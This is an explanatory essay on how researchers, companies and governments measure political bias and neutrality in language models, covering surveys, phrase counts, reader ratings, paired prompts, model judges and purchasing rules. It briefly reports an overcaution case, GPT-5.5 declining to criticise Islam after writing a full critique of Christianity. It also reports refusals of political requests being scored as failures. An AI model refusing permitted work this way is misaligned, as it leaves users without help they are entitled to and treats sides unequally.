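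A model's answer may also depend more on the order of the options than on the content of the question. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites research in which political survey answers could become statistically random after a correction for the position of the options. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in which the text-predictor version of Mistral Nemo supported every policy when "Support" came first and opposed every policy when "Oppose" came first. The problem is less serious for assistants, since nearly all those they tested gave largely consistent answers when the order changed.

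Aldahoul and colleagues also showed that a model's apparent political position depends heavily on whom it is compared with. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. Compared with members of Congress, the models were spread across the gap between the two parties on the main partisan dimension. Most also looked moderate compared with the Supreme Court justices, although none reached the conservative end. Compared with voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

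Part of this difference comes from the material, since reacting to a bill is different from reacting to a survey question. But the survey results alone contain two possible centres. On a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1, the median voter is at about 0.30. A model at 0.40 would be left of the halfway point between the partisans but right of the median voter, so calling it "off-centre" would leave the direction unclear.

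An average can also hide strong positions that cancel out. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The left lean was concentrated in healthcare, public spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. These differences between issues are more useful to a reader than a single average distance from the public, which would hide them.

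### The words of politicians

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, adapted Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase method to language models. From speeches in Congress between 2010 and 2022, Rozado selected the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party. "Gun violence" and "minimum wage" are on the Democratic list, and "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases" on the Republican one. The models then wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and Rozado counted the phrases. The score is

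score = D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the phrases in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. A negative score means the model's language is closer to Democrats' language. All 20 assistants scored below zero, and the six text predictors also leaned toward Democrats, but much less.

Because the models wrote freely, forced choice cannot explain this result. Rozado also applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets, a check that is needed when a scale is moved from one kind of text to another. The outlets' scores correlated at 0.80 with their ratings by AllSides, a company that classifies American media as left, centre or right. The correlation confirms the order of the outlets but not the position of the zero point, because adding the same amount to every score would leave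 the correlation unchanged.

The zero point on Rozado's scale may not be neutral. He included two models that he had trained on political material, one left-wing and one right-wing. The left-wing model used many more Democratic phrases, but the right-wing one leaned only slightly towards Republican phrases. He suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget", in which case a text with no political slant would score left of zero. He treats this as speculation because there is no agreed sample of everyday language. He may have added to the problem by dropping phrases that were rare in the New York Times, since this could have removed some that conservatives use and the newspaper does not.

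The order may also be less reliable outside the news. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored Reddit comments with phrases from Congress and compared the results with seven other measures. The correlations were all positive but modest. Some of the weakness is probably noise, because a single comment is much shorter than a year of newspaper articles.

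Tam's experiment gives another reason for caution about a zero taken from Congress, because the point that best separated the two parties' tweets was not the point at which a language model gave neutral answers. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a classifier that predicts the author's party from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B (the numbers the model computes while reading a text). When the assistant version of the model read her 84 prompts, almost all of them fell on the Republican side of the classifier's boundary, yet the text it then wrote was even-handed.

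### Party positions in Sweden

In countries with several parties, auditors can compare models with the parties' stated policies. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues did this in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), before the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three online voting guides, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a social media post. Each request came in a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish.

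Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text, and Bruinsma and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). The guides record each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. For the 97 proposals with known party positions, the researchers averaged the distance between each party's position and the ratings of the texts that the tested model wrote in response to neutral requests.

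| Party | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Mistral | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
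| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and Sweden's largest. But the differences between parties were small, and none remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In the Chalmers University of Technology press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics and none of them supports a particular party. The exception in the title is Grok, which differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

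"The middle" is an interpretation, because the researchers measured distances to parties, not positions on a left–right scale. The scoring also affects which party looks closest. Parties can never be at zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text would be 1 point from a party wherever the party's position was mild and 2 points wherever it was strong. The model would therefore appear closest to the party with the smallest share of strong positions, whatever that party's politics. This matters most for GPT, whose texts were mainly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals.

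Some of the apparent moderation may also come from a tendency to argue for whatever the prompt proposes. When the request was neutral, no model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. For example, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although progressives would support only the first and conservatives only the second. A model that argues for both looks centrist because the two answers pull its average in opposite directions. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, a consistently conservative pattern. Unlike Faulborn and colleagues, Bruinsma and colleagues did not test each proposal together with its opposite, so the size of this effect is unknown. They had also not finished checking the judge's labels against human ones.

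### Central in Sweden, left of centre in the United States

Bruinsma and colleagues report that, in a similar study of American issues, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They attribute the contrast with Sweden to political context, since Swedish politics is generally further left on matters such as taxes and welfare. For example, the same answer in favour of publicly funded healthcare can be central among the Swedish parties but left-wing in the United States.

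The number of parties can produce the same contrast even when the public is identical. Suppose a country has a left-wing party at −5 and a right-wing party at +5, and a model is at −1. The model is closer to the left-wing party, so an auditor may report a left lean. If a third party forms at 0, the model is closest to the centre party, though neither the model nor the voters have changed. Comparisons with the two main American parties will almost always show a lean, because only a model exactly halfway between them is closer to neither.

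Studies of other European countries show that having several parties does not guarantee that models will land near the centre. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular voting guide, and found that the models leaned towards left-wing parties, the larger ones most strongly. All the models Barmettler tested were to the left of the Swiss parliament's centre on a questionnaire. The German and Swiss researchers had models answer a voting guide's questions, while Bruinsma and colleagues had them write texts, so the Swedish result may be due as much to the task as to the country.

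### The judgement of readers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let members of the public decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 contested questions to 24 models and removed the models' names from the answers. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 assessments, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The study's reference point is an answer that readers see as leaning towards neither party.

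*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw a left lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Readers rated an Alibaba model's answer as left-leaning; it argued for abolition and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. They rated a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments for both sides, as neutral. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a left slant in the models of seven of the companies.

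When OpenAI responded that it aims for neutrality, the researchers told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they measure how users see a model's default answers, not what its developer intends. User perception is arguably the right thing to measure for a company that wants people across the political spectrum to trust its product. Measuring it also requires no theory of ideology or list of partisan phrases.

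One objection is the hostile media effect, committed partisans' tendency to see neutral coverage as biased against their side. Psychologists described it in the 1980s, after pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports and each group found them slanted in favour of the other. If Republicans react to balanced answers this way, they will report a left lean that a detached reader would not see.

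A sample with both parties corrects for this only under certain conditions. Let s be the slant that a detached reader would see, with negative numbers for left. Republicans report s − r and Democrats report s + d, where r and d are the sizes of their hostile reactions. With equal numbers of each, the average is

s + (d − r)/2

The reactions cancel if they are equally strong. If a text is balanced (s = 0) but Republicans react with r = 2 and Democrats with d = 1, the average is −0.5, and the text appears to lean left.

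The Democrats' own ratings are therefore better evidence than the average. Democrats saw a left lean at seven of eight companies, and the hostile media effect alone cannot explain this, because it would make them see balanced answers as leaning right. In the formula, s + d can be negative only if s is below −d. The argument would fail if Democrats tended to recognize their own views in balanced text, which would make d negative.

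The evidence from a later round is less clear-cut. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more of a left lean than Democrats did. If a developer adjusted a model until Republicans rated it neutral, Democrats would probably see it as leaning right. Someone still has to decide how much each group's view should count, and weighting by population is a choice about representation that doesn't establish which point is neutral.

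Hall reports that Grok was the most left-leaning model in that round, even though its owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent critic of "woke" AI. Readers did not see the models' names, so they could not react to Musk's reputation. Other methods rank Grok very differently. Aldahoul and colleagues found xAI's models the most conservative on average, and in Sweden Grok was to the right of the other five models on migration, crime and gender. These researchers tested different versions at different times, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that a ranking from one method and year is a poor guide to the ranking from another.

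Paying people to rate texts is expensive, so many auditors use a model judge instead. Hall warns that models' ratings of political slant frequently differ from those of real Americans. That is a problem for any auditor who wants to describe slant as the public sees it. Rozado used a small OpenAI model to label assistants' policy recommendations as left, right or centrist, and the labels leaned left for every assistant tested. Without human ratings of the same texts, it is hard to know how much of that lean ordinary readers would notice.

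### When the centre moves or the majority is wrong

Any reference point based on public opinion reflects opinion at a particular time. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. A program that gave supportive answers throughout would have been well to the left of the public in 1996 and with the majority by the early 2020s. Bruinsma and colleagues note that the Swedish Social Democrats have moved to the right on crime and defence. A model that relied on older texts about the party could therefore misplace the current centre. An auditor can repeat a survey every year, but the Political Compass still uses essentially the same propositions as in 2001.

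Language models could move the centre of public opinion by changing their users' views. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in an experiment in which American voters discussed a policy with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, it shifted opinions by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations without that instruction. Without the instruction, they detected no effect. Default answers are therefore unlikely to pull the public towards the models' positions quickly, but a developer or government that instructed a model to persuade could shift the opinion that auditors use as their reference point.

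A majority can also be wrong about facts. In most of Gallup's surveys since the early 1990s, at least 60% of Americans have said that crime had risen nationally over the past year, although crime fell over most of that period. Suppose a question has two answer options and 60% of the public chooses the wrong one. A model that always answers correctly disagrees with 60% of the public, while a model that always repeats the mistake disagrees with only 40%. An auditor who treated the public as neutral would score the accurate model as more biased.

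Readers' judgements have the same weakness. According to Harrison, Hall acknowledges that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral and a correct one as not neutral. He also warns that always presenting both sides may reinforce the status quo. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that each person should decide. Almost nobody would call that a good answer, even though it treated the two evenly.

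Public opinion is a more defensible reference point for questions of value, such as whether to keep the death penalty, if the auditor names the country and the date. For this reason, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose topics without a clear right answer. But somebody has to sort the questions first, and Hall calls it "enormously difficult" to decide which ones the evidence has settled. Many questions involve both fact and value. On climate, most of the models Aldahoul and colleagues tested were to the left of strong Democrats. A model could get there by stating the science accurately, favouring a particular policy, or both, and its distance from the median voter would be the same in each case.

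## Does treating both sides alike make a model neutral?

A developer can check whether a model helps one political side as well as the other, using equality between the two answers as the reference point instead of a political centre. This removes the need to survey voters or place parties on a scale. The method suits requests to argue a case, but it is a poor guide to questions of fact, where one side may have most of the evidence. It also reveals little about the position a model takes when nobody has assigned it one.

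### From a pair of prompts to a score

Suppose a model is asked to "Write a persuasive essay arguing that Democrats have the better healthcare policy", and then gets the same request with "Republicans" in place of "Democrats". It answers the first with three detailed paragraphs that cite research, and the second with four bullet points, the last of which concedes that critics disagree. Under the method in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a model judge rates the two answers on three criteria, without having to decide which party has the better policy. The pair fails on even-handedness because one side received more depth and better evidence. One of the two answers acknowledges an opposing perspective, so the rate for that criterion is 50%. The third criterion is refusal, and neither answer refuses.

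Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and published results for six models in November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considers the first four about equal. All six models, including those that scored high on even-handedness, mentioned the other side's view in fewer than half of their answers. Opus 4.1 mentioned it most often, in 46% of its answers, and Grok 4 did so in 34%.

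The comparison between companies is less reliable than these figures make it look. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system instructions, which tell it to be even-handed in the way the test measures, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The company reports that system instructions can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. Since early 2024 it has also trained Claude on written character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Claude's high score shows that this training and these instructions produced the behavior Anthropic wanted, but it doesn't establish that Claude is neutral.

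Outsiders can check Anthropic's work because it published the pairs and the judge's instructions. In May 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, ran newer models on the same pairs for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 82%, while Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Grok's fall from 96% may be due to the newer version, the different judge or another change in the setup, so it is weak evidence that xAI made Grok less even-handed.

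### OpenAI's written standard

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures bias one answer at a time, using a model judge that compares each answer with a written standard. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, two have a mild liberal or conservative slant, and two are emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control". The judge, OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer on five axes.

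| Axis | What the judge penalizes |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the slant of the question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not request only one |
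| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard of objectivity in its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave. It used these answers to develop the judge's scoring guide and to check the judge's scores. The company chose the questions, the standard, the reference answers and the judge, and it tested only its own four models.

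Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The two older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples also scored above zero, so they count as slightly biased under its own guide. The models' answers were further from the standard on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

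OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any sign of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

### Open questions

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a simpler test, published by The Washington Post in June 2026. The newspaper put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both, so a balanced answer was one that contained both.

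GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning ones in the rest.

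GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost tied on Anthropic's pairs but at opposite ends of the Post's ranking. These results are compatible because a model can argue any assigned side equally well and still give the progressive answer whenever a question leaves the side open. Such a model would pass every pair of essay requests but fail every one of the Post's questions. Anthropic's set includes some requests for the model's opinion, but most of its prompts ask for help with a position the user has already chosen.

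### Training a model to be consistent

Some slant is visible only when two answers are compared, because each might seem reasonable on its own. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles for the American left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and requests both favourable and critical texts about each subject. When asked to criticize Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique that covered abuse, colonialism, patriarchy and hypocrisy. When asked to criticize Islam, the other subject in the pair, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique, which mostly blamed particular laws, governments and extremist movements.

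A model judge scores each pair in two ways. For sentiment consistency, it reads both answers together and rates how far their rhetoric differs, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective omission. For helpfulness consistency, it rates each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. The researchers use both scores because a model can do well on either one and still answer badly. A model that hedges on everything can score well on sentiment consistency without helping either side, while a model that adopts the framing of every request can score well on helpfulness consistency even though each answer is manipulative in the direction the user wanted. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

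They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. Half of the training rewarded direct help. For the other half, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning anchor text on each topic and scored the trained model's answers between them, from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the midpoint. The reward for these answers was

reward = balance × helpfulness

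The reward is a balance factor, which is highest at a score of 3, multiplied by a usefulness factor, so a bland answer can't get a high reward just for being balanced. If both factors run from 0 to 1, a refusal that leans neither way gets 1 × 0 = 0, while a useful answer with a slight slant might get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

After training, Qwen's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Its score on Anthropic's pairs, which were not used in training, rose from 82% to 98%. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to judge these results, so the gains were not simply due to Qwen adapting to how Gemini scores responses.

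Developers can evidently train a model to treat both sides alike, but what it learns to treat as balanced depends on the anchors, a risk that the researchers acknowledge. They have not tested anchors written by people. Choosing counterparts also means assuming a particular political setting. Islam belongs with the left only in American party politics, and in Pakistan its most vocal defenders would be religious conservatives. Auditors who swap countries instead of parties, as in some studies of censorship, also have to find true counterparts.

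### When the evidence favours one side

The main objection to equal treatment is that it can create false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". If nearly all the evidence supports one answer, presenting two answers as equally well supported misinforms the user.

A tester might ask a model for studies showing that vaccines cause autism, and then for studies showing that they do not. Large studies in several countries have found no link, and The Lancet retracted the best-known paper that suggested one. Anthropic's criterion for even-handedness includes similar strength of evidence on both sides. A model could meet it here only by inventing support for the first claim or withholding support for the second, so an accurate model would fail.

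Treating both sides alike works much better for a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Facts about young people's turnout or political knowledge are relevant, but they cannot settle how mature a voter should be or how much say people should have in decisions that affect them. Each side can make a serious case, so a model that wrote a strong essay for one and a weak one for the other would be favouring a side. Prompting it for both essays would reveal this.

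On a question that mixes fact and value, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, a good answer reports the evidence about jobs accurately and treats the competing priorities evenly. A judge who gives a single score for symmetry cannot assess these two tasks separately.

Both companies recognize the problem in their written standards. Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalizes uneven coverage only where several views are legitimate. But Anthropic's overall score gives every pair of prompts the same weight, including those that request research supporting a given position, where an honest answer is most likely to be lopsided. OpenAI's exception leaves its judge to decide which views are legitimate.

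When the Washington Post asked models whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's coding rewards equal treatment of both sides, so it counts this argument towards balance. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the topics tested conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that demanding them would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

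This objection is sound for vaccines but easy to abuse. Whoever decides which questions are settled can exempt a favoured answer from the test of balance. If a left-wing developer treated too many questions as settled, the exemptions would hide the slant that the test should detect. Deciding which questions are settled therefore requires rules that people in both camps can inspect and apply.

### Sorting the prompts first

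Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) present one such set of rules in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They work with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems. Hall is also one of the political scientists who surveyed Americans about perceived slant. The team interviewed senior figures from journalism, foreign policy, intelligence and other fields about how they judge a model's answer. The experts converged on a flowchart that classifies the prompt before anyone judges the answer.

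When a user asks for an argument for one position, known as a directed prompt, the model should give a one-sided answer, and a refusal counts as a failure of neutrality. A loaded prompt contains a false premise or pejorative wording, which the model should correct without overcorrecting. A "should" question calls for a balanced answer that does not steer the user. The rules also count it as a failure to treat well-supported and poorly supported claims as equivalent. An accurate answer about vaccines and a balanced answer about the voting age can therefore both pass.

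To find out whether people can apply the rules consistently, Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts label about 160 answers independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was approximately neutral and 0.65 on whether it leaned left, right or neither way, just below the minimum of 0.67 that the researchers had set. The team's model judge, calibrated on earlier expert labels, matched the final human verdicts on neutrality well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) of 0.86 out of 1.

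Agreement of this kind shows that the rules are clear, but they could still be wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere and that a different panel of experts might have produced different targets. Contestable judgements can enter through their rules for assessing cited sources, for example. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same organization, lists Al Jazeera as state-controlled but treats the BBC and NPR as editorially independent.

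Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products, a fair criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's evaluation has this conflict of interest, but anyone can inspect its pairs. Forum AI's evaluation is mostly closed to inspection because the company keeps its test questions private, so that developers cannot train on them, and its full flowcharts are proprietary.

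Wilde and colleagues applied the rules to four models' answers to 3,135 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the neutrality test on 83.0% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 on 82.2%, GPT-5.5 on 74.8% and Grok 4.3 on 70.1%. Among the failures with a clear direction, left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by 15.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, 12.7 to 1 for Claude and 4.9 to 1 for Gemini, while Grok's leaned right by 4.2 to 1. These ratios cover only the failures, so even if all of GPT-5.5's failures had a direction, about 24% of its total answers would lean left and 1.5% right. Three models still lean left under rules that excuse accurate answers to factual questions, so false balance in the simpler tests is unlikely to fully explain that lean.

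### Coverage in proportion to the sources

Wikipedia's neutrality rule instead requires an article to cover the significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. If nine in ten reliable sources support one account of an event, that account should receive roughly nine-tenths of the space, whereas equal treatment would give it half. When the sources are evenly divided between two accounts, both rules give each account half the space.

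*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* gave four model judges a definition of neutrality that included this principle and a ban on exaggerating fringe views. The judges rated each site's article on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Together, they rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia those from socially liberal ones.

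To test whether this definition favoured Wikipedia, the researchers removed it and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same and only about 4% switched between favourable and unfavourable, so the wording of the definition mattered little. The ratings could still favour Wikipedia, because language models learn from a lot of Wikipedia text and may have absorbed its idea of a neutral article.

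Proportional coverage also makes the list of reliable sources the reference point. Elon Musk, whose company xAI runs Grokipedia, argues that Wikipedia becomes "an extension of legacy media propaganda" by accepting the established media as valid sources. Whether or not he is right, two encyclopedias could follow the proportional rule faithfully and still give different accounts of a politician because their editors trusted different newspapers.

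### Is neutrality a matter of degree?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no method can achieve full neutrality. A commitment to neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. An observer also cannot confirm that an action is neutral from its consequences, which are uncertain, or from the intention behind it, which is hidden.

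They therefore propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without addressing the question directly, present all reasonable views, or label the answer's bias. A whole system can give every user the same answer, adapt to each user's outlook, or come with a disclosure of its general bias. The eighth is a market with many different models. Each approach has a drawback. Refusal is clear and treats all views alike, but it leaves the user without help. Presenting all reasonable views is informative, but it makes answers long, can make weak claims seem more credible than they are, and requires somebody to define "reasonable".

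The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing against claims that a model is free of bias in every sense, but less convincing against claims that one response is more even-handed than another. An auditor can compare two texts without knowing their consequences or anyone's intentions. By almost any definition, a response that gives each party three paragraphs is more even-handed than one that gives one party three paragraphs and the other four bullet points.

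However, the word "approximate" suggests that the methods approach a single target. If they did, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Four models were given several of the 2026 tests, which allows a rough check.

| Model | Anthropic's pairs, 2026 rerun | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | *NewsBench* neutrality passes | Washington Post answers with only left-leaning arguments |
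|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% | 83.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% | not tested | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 40% |

Gemini does best on every measure except helpfulness consistency, which suggests that "more neutral" can have a meaning beyond a single test. The other models' ranks depend on the measure. GPT-5.5 is just behind Gemini on the pairs and last in the Post's test. Grok is last on the first four measures and second on the fifth, and its one-sided answers leaned left in the Post's test but right in *NewsBench*. The settings and questions differed, so some of this disagreement may be noise, but a gap as large as GPT-5.5's suggests that the tests measure different kinds of neutrality. Models can be compared as more or less neutral under one definition at a time,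 so a developer who reports progress has to state which definition it used.

### The judge's own reference point

A scoring guide leaves a model judge to decide exactly how much difference between two answers is too much. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as judges using the same criteria on a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had requested, while Claude failed such pairs. The judges differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

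Anthropic reports that the two judges agreed on 92% of verdicts about even-handedness, compared with 85% among human raters in a similar exercise. Much of the judges' agreement could be due to chance. The six models scored about 90% on average, and two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Models may also agree more often than people do because they learned from similar text, and that kind of agreement would not make their verdicts more accurate.

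The four judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* differed widely in strictness. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, so any estimate of the share of Wikipedia that is neutral depends heavily on the judge. But all four, including Grok, the model that wrote Grokipedia, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. The difference was smallest in Grok's ratings, which could reflect leniency towards its own work or a general tendency to rate the two similarly.

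Using judges from several companies can expose a judge that favours its maker's product, and it shows which conclusions hold when the judge changes. It does not remove a bias that the judges share. If one judge rates a neutral text at −0.5 on a left–right scale and another rates it at −0.3, their average is still off by 0.4. Adding a third judge with the same bias would make the result seem more reliable, but it would not make it more accurate.

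Comparison with people's ratings can reveal a shared error if those people are a suitable reference point. Goldfarb and colleagues found a large shared error in judgments of the quality of cited sources. When identifying bad sources, a judge that followed the experts' rules had an agreement of 0.79 with the experts, where 0 is chance. Two judges that had to devise their own rules reached 0.03 and 0.30. Those two had seen no expert labels, so the difference shows the value of expert guidance as a whole, not of one particular rule.

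An auditor can also avoid part of the problem by measuring a change instead of a position. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a test of this kind from the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 ChatGPT users sent the same political questions from their own accounts, asking each one twice with ChatGPT's memory of them switched on and twice with it off. Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which were personalized.

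Let s be an answer's true slant and b a constant error in the judge's ratings. The error disappears when the researchers subtract one rating from the other:

(s_on + b) − (s_off + b) = s_on − s_off

Repeating each question under the same setting shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. In the preliminary results, a personalized answer differed from a non-personalized one by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two non-personalized answers differed from each other. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The shift came from what the answers emphasized. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

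Fisher and colleagues propose giving every user the same answer as one approximation of neutrality, and ChatGPT therefore falls slightly short of it. An audit from a fresh account would miss this. The subtraction does not correct every fault in a judge, since a judge that overlooks subtle slant would still make the shift look too small. It also removes the zero point along with the error, so CITP's comparison cannot establish whether the answers were neutral with the memory off.

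## What happens when a government defines neutrality?

A government's definition of neutrality is harder for a developer to ignore than a researcher's, because a government can refuse to buy a model or forbid a company to offer it. The United States has set a standard of neutrality for the models federal agencies buy, and China has set a standard of acceptable content for the models its public uses. The US government also tests Chinese models against a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points.

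### The American purchasing rule

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

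One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users requested pictures of them. This is easy to score as an error because a historical record exists. The order's definition of DEI is harder to apply. It covers both the suppression of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists study whether unconscious bias affects decisions such as hiring. A model that reported their research accurately would satisfy the first principle but might violate the second.

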